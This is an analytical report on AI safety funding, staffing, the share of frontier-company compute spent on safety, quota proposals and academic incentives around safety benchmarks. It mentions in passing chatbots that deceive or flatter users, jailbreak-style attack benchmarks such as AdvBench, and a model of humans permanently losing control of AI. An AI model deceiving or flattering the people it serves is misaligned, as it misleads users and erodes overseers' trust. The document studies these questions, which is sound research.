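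Government funding can be large for this field. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, started in June 2025 with $30 million from philanthropic donors, as Fortune (2025) reported. In October 2026 its founder, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million. That is over a third of what the nine private funders together gave in 2025, although the governments may pay it out over several years.

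### Whether people or money is scarcer

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, says the bottleneck is a shortage of people. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview, METR can raise the money it needs and offers salaries of up to $503,000, but it has only 35 staff and wants many times more.

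METR can't fill jobs that pay half a million dollars, yet MATS turned away more than 2,000 fellowship applicants. The likely reason is that the field has plenty of talented beginners but too few senior researchers to supervise them, which is what MATS found when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Whatever the budget, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. So organizations hire people who need almost no supervision, and they rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust, which beginners find hard to get.

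AI may be making this worse. Some of the people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. Organizations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. Some new programs are for experienced professionals instead. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid placement at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals.

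Funders are also short of staff. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, though he calls this a low-confidence figure that took him 20 minutes. If they have to place $1.78 billion in 2026, each is responsible for $30 million to $60 million on average. At Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them, which looks to applicants like a shortage of money.

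Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was still Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held it back. But he said that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. His account suggests that hiring more grantmakers wouldn't be enough unless they also helped researchers develop better proposals, which Hazell says is a large part of the job.

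All these people have an interest in the answer. Barnes is recruiting, MATS trains researchers, and Hazell wrote his essay to persuade readers to become grantmakers. A shortage of staff at $503,000 may also be partly a shortage of money, since a richer employer might hire them by paying more. Still, grants are expected to grow by more than 200% in a year, while the highest estimate of staff growth is 40%. If the money arrives, experienced people will be scarcer than funding for some time. Particular groups can still be short of money because, as Hazell notes, donors sometimes refuse to fund whole kinds of work.

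The people that safety organizations lack resemble the researchers who answered the surveys. If 70% of the 20,000 researchers Grace and colleagues contacted want more safety research, that is 14,000 supporters. If 1% of them moved into safety full-time, the 140 new researchers would increase the technical headcount by nearly a quarter. Not all of them could supervise others straight away. Many conference authors are still students, and experience in machine learning doesn't guarantee a good sense of which safety projects are worth doing. Employers told MATS that this was perhaps the hardest skill to develop. But a program built for beginners does little to attract an established researcher who would have to give up a lab or a good salary.

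### Bengio's call to leave

Frontier developers employ many of the senior safety researchers that other organizations want. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio asked these researchers to quit. He argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race between companies enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you". He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that company staff have far more information and resources than anyone outside.

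Jacob Coxon had already resigned from Anthropic in September, publicly warning about the risks AI companies are taking. He described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and focused on making their own part of it as safe as they could. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gives a similar reason for moving to METR, arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

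Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view that the companies may be racing toward catastrophe. The disagreement is therefore about both how dangerous AI is and whether safety researchers can change what a company does from the inside. If they can, a mass departure would remove the people best placed to object to a dangerous release, but if they can't, their presence may do little except reassure the public.

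Moves like Benton's don't add to the number of safety researchers, because the headcount already includes both organizations. They could still help the field grow if the people who leave have more time to supervise newcomers. Many people are also currently moving in the other direction. If most of Anthropic's 200 fellows belong to the past cohorts it describes, the company has hired about 50 to 70 of them, which is more than METR's entire staff.

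### The 1-to-10,000 ratio

People often express the neglect of safety as a ratio of safety spending to capabilities spending. One version says that for every dollar spent on safety, developers spend $10,000 on making AI more capable. It appears in Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, in a summary that a language model wrote, next to an estimate that safety funding is $150 million to $400 million a year. Both can't be right:

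$150 million × 10,000 = $1.5 trillion

$400 million × 10,000 = $4 trillion

The second figure is about the size of Japan's economy. Applying the ratio to the Bulletin's total for 2026 would put capabilities spending at $17.8 trillion, more than half the annual output of the United States.

A much narrower definition of safety wouldn't rescue the ratio easily. Even the strictest paper count, at 0.04%, comes to about 1 in 2,500.

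More realistic totals vary widely depending on what they include. Suppose capabilities research costs $50 billion a year in salaries and computing power, or $500 billion including data center construction.

| Safety spending | Against $50 billion | Against $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $541 million (nine funders, 2025) | 1 to 92 | 1 to 924 |
| $1.78 billion (nine funders, 2026) | 1 to 28 | 1 to 281 |

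Data centers also run products for customers, so counting their whole cost as capabilities research makes safety look more neglected than it is. Leaving out the whole cost makes safety look less neglected than it is, because developers need data centers to train bigger models.

The same summary makes another doubtful comparison, that safety research is growing by 21 to 24% a year while capabilities research is growing by 30 to 40%. The first range matches the growth rates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which rest on the assumption that organizations never change size. The second matches a reader's guess in the comments on that post, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and the number of machine learning papers. The summary also says that safety staff have tripled from about 400 since 2022, which would mean growth of about 40% a year, the top of its range for capabilities.

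Philanthropic grants are only part of safety funding, since companies pay for their own safety teams. Anthropic estimates that 6% of its research compute goes to safety, a ratio of about 1 to 16 between safety and other research.

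## What AI companies devote to safety

Anthropic's estimate of 6% is the best direct evidence of how much a frontier developer devotes to safety. Counts of company publications probably overstate the share, because frontier developers release a lot of their safety research and keep most of their capabilities research secret.

### Counts of company publications

Suppose a company has 100 research projects, six of them on safety. It publishes all six, and one in ten of the other 94.

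Safety share of projects: 6 ÷ 100 = 6%

Safety share of publications: 6 ÷ (6 + 9.4) ≈ 39%

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a trend for each company. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and falling steadily at Anthropic, which people Finke knows generally consider the most safety-minded of the three. But the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the count is not a reliable way to rank them.

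One reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment website, which Finke had not searched, so some of the apparent fall may only reflect where the company posts. Another noted that Google DeepMind freely publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models. This lowers its safety share compared with its rivals', whereas keeping non-safety research secret can raise a company's share.

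The second reader thought the important question was how much of the work on the most advanced language models is about safety. Finke expected companies to release their successful results after about six months, and asked whether leaving out unrelated papers would be enough to answer it. The reader replied that only private data could answer it, because companies rarely share research that improves their best models.

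### What the 6% includes

Compute figures avoid this problem because unpublished research uses chips too. Anthropic also describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

Anthropic estimated that 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety from July 13 to 20. According to IT之家, the estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, such as a project that makes Claude both more truthful and more useful. Anthropic also excluded the compute that runs its safety classifiers, and calls the estimate conservative.

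The news reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 reports that 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI goes to safety. EconoTimes reports that 12% of all research compute goes to AI-driven research, in which case it isn't a safety figure.

A single week could easily be unusual. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute a week and other research uses 94, mostly to train one large model. When the training run ends, other research drops to 44 units for a while, and safety's share doubles from 6% to 12% even though the safety teams haven't changed their work. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organizations monitor such figures, which would help if the figures were published regularly.

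Six percent can still be a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used Anthropic's stock-market filing to calculate that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research and development took between 50% and 73% of the total, safety's part for the quarter was:

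$10 billion × 50% × 6% = $300 million

$10 billion × 73% × 6% ≈ $440 million

This estimate is rough because it applies one week's percentage to three months. Even so, one company may be spending more on safety compute in half a year than the $541 million that the nine private funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave in all of 2025. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, its spending on safety compute would double in a year even if safety's share of the total halved.

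### Why capabilities get most of the compute

The share may be low because companies put their compute where customers will pay for it, though Anthropic's filing only partly supports this explanation. Demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded supply, so the company could presumably sell more to customers and keep less for research. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute more than the revenue it would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of its rivals.

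Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing similarly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also says it will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If he is right, competition over future models does more than current customers to hold down the share devoted to safety.

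Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. Some of those sacrifices don't show up in compute figures. According to Gan, the filing describes delayed releases and initial limits on who could use new models, so that safety measures could catch up. The sales lost to such a delay could exceed the cost of the chips for a large safety experiment.

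### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead a new team for this, called Superalignment. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that Superalignment never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

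The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of only the compute OpenAI had in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is now tripling every year. If its total compute had grown at that rate since 2023 and the team had received 20% of the original amount every year, the team's share would have fallen to about 7% in 2024 and 2% in 2025.

| Year | OpenAI's total compute | Pledged to alignment | Share |
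|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2024 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |

If fully kept, the pledge would have amounted to 2% of OpenAI's compute over the four years (80 ÷ 4,000). That is probably less than Anthropic's share. Anthropic devotes 6% of its research compute to safety, which is about 3 to 4.5% of its total compute if research takes half to three quarters of the total.

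The public estimates for OpenAI don't separate safety from other research. The estimates Gan cites put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

Stock-market filings may not show how much AI companies devote to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. But the company also states, in a passage Gan quotes, that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so Gan had to rely on the September estimate for safety's share. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June, and OpenAI should follow next year, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Investors will want to know what these companies spend on compute, but they have less reason to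 ask how much of it goes to safety.

### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its research compute more than fivefold to reach a third. The comparison is rough, because budgets also include salaries and ethical use covers a lot that Anthropic's estimate leaves out.

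Salaries may not help much at a company that spends most of its research budget on chips. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $9 billion on research compute, and safety gets 6% of the compute. Even if every researcher worked on safety, its share of the budget would be:

($1 billion + $0.54 billion) ÷ $10 billion ≈ 15%

To reach a third, the company would have to give safety far more compute, whether or not its researchers had a good use for it.

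The 2026 proposals are mostly about compute. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for openly shared safety research, along with a monthly limit on risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Each report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities, so that readers could judge the labels.

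In their made-up example, a company today uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other research. Slowing down would cut capabilities research to 20%, but 51% would then go to customers. A limit on capabilities research does not set a minimum for safety, so a company could obey it by selling all the freed compute to customers and giving its safety teams nothing extra.

Governments have so far asked for less. In a September 2026 White House accord, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess the controls. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety.

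### Whether customers or capabilities research should give up compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out where extra safety compute should come from. The company in the model starts with 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Its total compute doubles every six months.

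Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. The speed of capabilities research depends on the square root of its compute, so halving its share cuts the speed at any given stage to 71%. This delays the finish by only 4.1 months, because the company's total compute keeps growing in the meantime. Safety knowledge builds up at a rate of

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

where 1 is the rate at the starting share. Half of the learning needs no compute of its own, since the company also learns from studying models it has already released. Doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.

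The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Half of it, at full speed, comes from the time the company spends at each level of capability, and half from each advance to a higher level. Safety knowledge reduces both. If *S* is the amount of knowledge, the remaining danger is

original danger × *e*^(−*S*)

so knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows.

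A regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible under two limits. Customers can lose no more than a fixed amount of service, which is 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months in Gan's main case. No stage of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the company.

AI progress stays on schedule if the compute for safety research comes from what would have served customers, but slows if it comes from capabilities research. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but it also means that the world spends longer with each dangerous model and customers wait longer for better ones.

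The best source of safety compute depends on whether customers can immediately use the half of the compute that capabilities research no longer needs at the end of the 18 months. If they can, a delay would hurt them a lot, so it is better to take safety compute from customers now. Otherwise, a delay would hurt them little, and capabilities research should contribute too. In the main case, the threshold is whether customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the finish.

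| Plan | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Capabilities research pays, if customers can't use the freed compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |
| Customers pay, mostly early on | 50% | 25.8%, later 5% | 24.2%, later 45% | 52.1% |

In these results, the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes from. Moving the research to the start instead of spreading it evenly lowers the chance of catastrophe by another 5.6 percentage points, while taking the compute from capabilities research instead of from customers lowers it by at most 2.9.

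The answer changes for a company that already devotes more than about 64% of its compute to research. Taking one percentage point from research then causes so little delay that research should contribute, regardless of what customers can use later. Anthropic's filing shows that at least 73% of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

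The model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for estimating the odds of disaster. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the value of safety research by assuming that a one-year pause would reduce that 75% to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, and it also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the danger continues, taking a constant share from customers still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

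The dividing line of 63.5% is also sensitive to how much customers value extra service. It falls to 43% if they value it almost as much as what they already have. If they quickly lose interest in more, it rises to 240%, which means that research should always contribute. The model also leaves out researchers. If experienced staff are as scarce as safety organizations report, tripling the compute might achieve much less than the formula predicts.

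### Relabelling work to meet a quota

A company required to devote a fifth of its research compute to safety might meet the quota by relabeling existing work. Suppose 6% of its research compute goes to work that improves only safety, 15% to work that improves both safety and capabilities, and 79% to work that improves only capabilities. Under Anthropic's rule, which counts only the first kind, its safety share is 6%. If work that improves both also counts, the share is 21%, which meets the quota.

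Training a chatbot on people's preferences can count as safety work or product development, depending on who describes it, as the dispute over safetywashing shows. Dean and Larsen list misclassified work among the loopholes that worry them most, and warn that companies can drift into it without intending to deceive. They also worry about research run on outside compute that never enters the company's total.

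They would count all work that helps capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take much the same approach. They would rather class harmless work as capabilities than miss work that advances capabilities, and they don't much mind how small jobs are classed. If safety research proved too hard to distinguish from capabilities research, they would consider counting even narrow safety work as capabilities.

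These rules make cheating harder, but they also undercount safety work because they exclude methods that make models both safer and more useful. If a company had to devote a minimum share of its resources to safety, it would have a reason to prefer methods with no commercial value, even when a commercially useful method would reduce risk more.

Audits may also be too imprecise to enforce a small quota. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep errors to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example. An auditor could then tell whether a company had cut capabilities research from 64% to 20%, but not whether it had doubled non-capabilities research from 4% to 8%.

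A company can also meet a compute quota with safety work that is real but nearly useless. Running the same test a thousand times uses a lot of compute, and an auditor would correctly count it as safety work. To catch this, the auditor would have to judge the quality of the research, which is much harder than counting chip-hours.

Gan's results suggest that getting the labels right is still worthwhile. He compared 13 versions of the model with different assumptions about how safety research works, and looked for a fixed plan that would do reasonably well in all of them. In the ten where safety research didn't also advance capabilities, the plan's chance of catastrophe was at most 0.28 percentage points above the lowest achievable. In the worst of the other three, it was 5.9 points above, in the main case where customers can use the freed compute. Knowing in advance whether safety research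 would advance capabilities removed all of that excess, but knowing whether it would be unproductive removed none.

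## Academic incentives and the supply of benchmarks

Academic careers depend on papers, and papers are easier to write in a field that already has agreed problems and standard tests. If safety research lacks these, a researcher could want more of it and still have career reasons to work on something else. The evidence for this is mixed. Safety articles get more citations than other AI articles, and even a strong bias among reviewers would explain only a small part of safety's low share of conference papers. The effect of incentives is clearer in the kind of safety research people do, since nearly all of it relies on scores a computer can calculate.

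### From careers to topics

"Pragmatic AI Safety" made an early version of this argument in 2022. It estimated that a typical machine learning student at a top university led two papers at leading conferences in five or six years. Students who went on to become professors at top universities usually had at least eight papers when they graduated, or about one every eight months. A student on that schedule can't easily spend two years on a project that may never produce a paper.

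The papers also have to get past busy reviewers. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, about four each. A reviewer can quickly see that a method raised the best score on a well-known benchmark from 81% to 83%. A paper reporting that language models sometimes deceive their users takes more work to judge, because the reviewer must first decide whether its definition of deception is sensible and whether its test measures deception.

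The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the problems, methods and standards that researchers in a field share. For years, ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, gave image recognition a paradigm. Researchers agreed that the task was to name what was in each picture and that the score was the share of correct answers. In a field without a paradigm, researchers disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. They have to begin each paper by defending their own answers, and an improvement on one team's test may mean nothing to another team.

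Supporters of Pragmatic AI Safety wanted to turn parts of the safety problem into tasks with a score. A good metric lets researchers compare methods and notice small gains, and automatic scoring is faster, cheaper and more consistent than having people do the scoring. These supporters judged that about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2021 were about safety and thought the right share was probably over 30%. The opinion surveys did not include a question about this kind of target.

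The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* also recommends benchmarks for attracting researchers to a new subfield, but warns that good ones are hard to build. One serious fault, such as high cost or a weak connection to the real problem, can ruin an otherwise good benchmark.

One reader of the 2022 posts objected that this approach reduces safety to finding good metrics for safe behavior, and that people also need theory to spot dangers no benchmark covers. The objection is a reason to doubt that raising benchmark scores will make AI safe, but the account of what universities and conferences reward could still be right.

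If academic incentives and a shortage of benchmarks hold back safety research, we would expect conferences to accept safety papers less often than other papers, or researchers to cite them less. We would also expect safety research to grow once good tests exist, and to concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure.

### Citations

The average safety article from 2018 to 2023 has 28 citations, according to ETO, while the average AI article has 16. Safety research therefore doesn't appear to face a simple citation penalty.

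But the two groups of articles differ in several ways besides subject, including age. Safety research has grown faster than AI research as a whole, so the average safety article is newer and has had less time to collect citations. Correcting for age would increase safety's lead.

Fast growth in a field also raises citations per paper, though. Suppose every paper cites ten papers from the previous year in its own field. If the field publishes 100 papers every year, each paper gets an average of ten citations the year after it appears. If the field grows from 100 papers one year to 200 the next, the first 100 get an average of twenty each, even though researchers don't regard them more highly.

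Citation counts also depend heavily on where an article appears. The totals in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of seven leading conferences, work out to about 230 citations per paper at ICLR and 56 at AAAI. Safety research, broadly defined, seems roughly twice as common at leading conferences as in AI research generally. Suppose that 5% of AI articles and 10% of safety articles appear at leading conferences, and that those articles get 100 citations each while all others get 12.

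AI articles: 5% × 100 + 95% × 12 ≈ 16

Safety articles: 10% × 100 + 90% × 12 ≈ 21

With these made-up numbers, the choice of venue would account for four or five of the twelve extra citations.

ETO's count also includes robustness and explainability, which interest researchers in many other areas, so the average could hide a penalty for frontier safety research. And a few famous papers can raise an average a lot without helping the typical author.

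So these figures don't show that a researcher who switched to safety would gain citations. But if doing safety research, broadly defined, reduces citations, the other differences would have to be large enough to offset that loss and also produce the whole lead.

### Acceptance at conferences

The conference counts cover only accepted papers, so they can't show how often reviewers reject safety papers. They can still show how much a bias among reviewers could explain. Let *p* be safety's share of accepted papers, and suppose that conferences accept safety papers *k* times as often as other papers. Safety's share of submitted papers is then

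*p* ÷ (*p* + *k* × (1 − *p*))

For the 8.3% share in 2026, this gives:

| How often conferences accept safety papers | Safety's share of submissions |
|---|---|
| As often as other papers | 8.3% |
| Three quarters as often | 10.8% |
| Half as often | 15.3% |

Even if safety papers had half the usual chance of acceptance, about 85% of submissions would still be about something else. Bias could do more damage by discouraging people from starting safety projects, but conference records would not show those projects.

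Some evidence suggests that a paper's topic affects its chances of acceptance. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compared the acceptance rates of 146 topics from 2021 to 2026 with the overall rate. For 59 topics, the difference was larger than chance would usually produce, while luck alone would account for about seven such results. Some topics may attract better papers, so the study also tested whether a paper's topics helped predict its acceptance once the year and the reviewers' scores were known. They did, but only slightly. The test statistic was 341, compared with about 277 for meaningless topic labels.

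This test could miss the bias that the incentive argument describes. If reviewers give safety papers low scores because the papers don't beat a familiar benchmark, the scores already reflect the bias, so controlling for them hides it.

Reviewers reward more than benchmark gains. At ICLR in 2024, they accepted 50% of papers on learning theory, which usually offer mathematical results about how programs learn, according to *From Replication to Redesign* (2025). The overall rate that year was 30.5%, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). The two rates may not be fully comparable, because some acceptance rates count withdrawn papers and others don't. ICLR's rate for 2026, for example, is 27.4% of all valid submissions but 39% of the papers that received a decision. Still, theory papers don't seem to suffer from their lack of benchmarks, perhaps because reviewers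 can judge whether a proof is correct, whereas much safety research has neither a proof nor a standard benchmark.

AI reviewers might rate theory papers lower. *From Replication to Redesign* also tested a system in which a GPT model compared papers in pairs and ranked them. It would have accepted 12% of the learning theory papers and 56% of the robotics papers. If conferences relied on systems like this, researchers might have even more reason to choose projects with concrete results.

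### A separate track for alignment

AAAI has given alignment its own track, so that alignment papers compete with one another instead of with capabilities research. In its call for papers for the 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) says it wants to present alignment problems as research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Reviewers judge whether a paper addresses a central problem in alignment and whether its evaluation shows that it helps people achieve or understand alignment. A paper can therefore be accepted for improving understanding, even if it doesn't beat a previous benchmark score.

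The track is small. The alignment papers in the AAAI (2025) proceedings fill 586 pages, which is about 65 to 75 papers if each takes eight or nine pages, or roughly 2% of the 3,182 AAAI papers that Silva and Oduro list for that year. In the AAAI (2026) proceedings, the track again fills one issue, while the total number of issues rose from 28 to 48. Most of the conference's growth was elsewhere, though alignment research didn't necessarily shrink, since issues vary in length.

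A track like this could help researchers whose work doesn't fit the usual criteria, but it can't explain the growth of safety research at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

### Growth after the tests arrived

Safety's share of papers at those three conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, just after new tests became available. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, shows that the number of new ones rose by 307% in 2023, to about four times the 2022 figure. One of the best known is AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used to check whether a chatbot refuses them. More than 2,600 papers and reports have cited it, although it appeared in a preprint that was never peer-reviewed.

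We would expect this if the incentive argument is right. By the end of 2023, a researcher with no background in safety could download a chat model, run a standard set of attacks on it, and report that a new attack succeeded more often or that a new defense blocked more attacks. Such a paper looks much like any other machine learning paper, and reviewers know how to judge it.

But the timing would be the same if the benchmarks had made no difference. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers a reason to worry about language models and a subject to study, which could have led to both the new benchmarks and the other safety papers. A benchmark is also usually published with its own paper, so some of the growth in safety papers came from the benchmark papers themselves.

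Comparing topics is a better check. Based on Silva and Oduro's shares, work on attacking, constraining or testing models grew from about 6 papers in 2020 to about 770 in 2025. Work on understanding models, mostly interpretability, grew from about 19 to about 420. The topics with ready-made tests grew much faster, as we would expect if tests attract researchers. But Ren and colleagues had no well-established interpretability benchmarks to examine in 2024, and work on understanding models still grew more than twentyfold. A topic can evidently grow fast without agreed tests if enough people find it interesting.

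The number of new benchmarks in the catalogue fell 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025, while the number of safety papers kept rising. Researchers may have been using existing tests, although catalogues also tend to be less complete for recent years.

The catalogue puts only 7 of its 195 benchmarks in its "popular" category, and 137 have code repositories that are no longer maintained. So safety researchers have plenty of tests but agree on few of them. In that respect the field still lacks a paradigm, and another benchmark wouldn't necessarily help.

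### The evidence in safety papers

The best-supported prediction is that safety researchers would concentrate on what is easy to measure. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence in each abstract and compared safety papers with ethics papers. A paper could count in more than one row.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
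| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only about 24 of the 2,182 safety papers study people, and about 9 audit a system.

Even in interpretability, at least 82% of papers (626 of 761) use automated metrics. This lower bound assumes that all of the roughly 135 safety papers without such metrics are about interpretability. Researchers without a standard benchmark seem to invent their own measurements, which gives reviewers a number to look at but makes papers hard to compare.

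These figures don't prove that career incentives are the cause. Researchers may also choose automated metrics because they are inexpensive and well suited to many questions about models. Testing whether a filter blocks requests for malware, for example, doesn't require interviews. The ethics papers show only that researchers can publish other kinds of evidence, often at conferences that specialize in ethics.

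Other questions require studies of people. A benchmark can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users, but not whether months of flattery change those users' decisions. If hardly anyone collects such evidence, the field will know much less about harms that depend on how people react.

### Why few researchers study people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics about what stops them from doing this kind of work, and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited most respondents through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, and 71% worked in academia. Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a very large effect). The last column covers the 32 whose main area was technical.

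| Barrier to studying people | Everyone | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Career effects got the lowest rating overall. The bottom two rows should be near the top if fear for their careers were the main thing holding researchers back.

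However, researchers who say they lack time may be describing a career problem. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work gives a good result. If a benchmark paper takes four months and a study of people takes a year, a researcher who chooses the study finishes the year with one paper instead of three, and may well describe this as not having enough time.

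Some interviewees also described pressure directly. One doctoral student's adviser "just wants to improve on the benchmarks", so the student planned to fit in the work that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another, in a highly theoretical group, worried that colleagues would take her less seriously if she studied people, and would assume she chose the topic because she was a woman. Bo and colleagues think such pressures can be severe for some people even though the average ratings are low.

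The survey may understate career worries because everyone in it already worked on safety or ethics, so it missed people who had stayed out of the field to protect their careers. Its questions also covered one kind of safety research, not the choice between safety and capabilities.

Researchers' beliefs, as well as the obstacles they face, explain some of the shortage of studies of people. When respondents rated how useful different methods would be for four kinds of AI risk, technical researchers' preference for studying people was 0.32 points weaker than social researchers'. Some interviewees had sound reasons for caution, such as badly controlled experiments and models that change before a study is finished. Still, researchers in every discipline valued studies of people more than their own current practice would suggest. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the gap between support for safety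 research and the amount of it, and here the same people reported both their views and their practice.

### When a good score is weak evidence

Even if more benchmarks brought more people into safety research, the resulting papers might not show that AI systems are safe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that the usual standards of machine learning suit capabilities research much better than safety research. Researchers can show that a system can do something by giving examples of it succeeding, but to show that it is safe they need evidence that it won't do something, even rarely and even when someone is trying to make it.

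A perfect score can leave a lot of room for failure. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test. If it fails on a fraction *f* of such requests, its chance of passing the whole test is

(1 − *f*)^500

That chance is still 5% when *f* is about 0.6%, so the test can't confidently rule out a failure rate that would mean 6,000 failures in a million harmful requests. This also assumes that real requests resemble those in the test, but attackers will look for ones that don't.

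Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of stronger evidence. Four reported worst-case results or results under attack, and nine discussed their limits seriously. Only one met the standard for openness, and only one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim.

This was a pilot for a larger study, and Navaie judged all the papers alone. Because it covered only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. It also had no comparison group of capabilities papers, so it can't show that safety research is any worse than the rest of machine learning.

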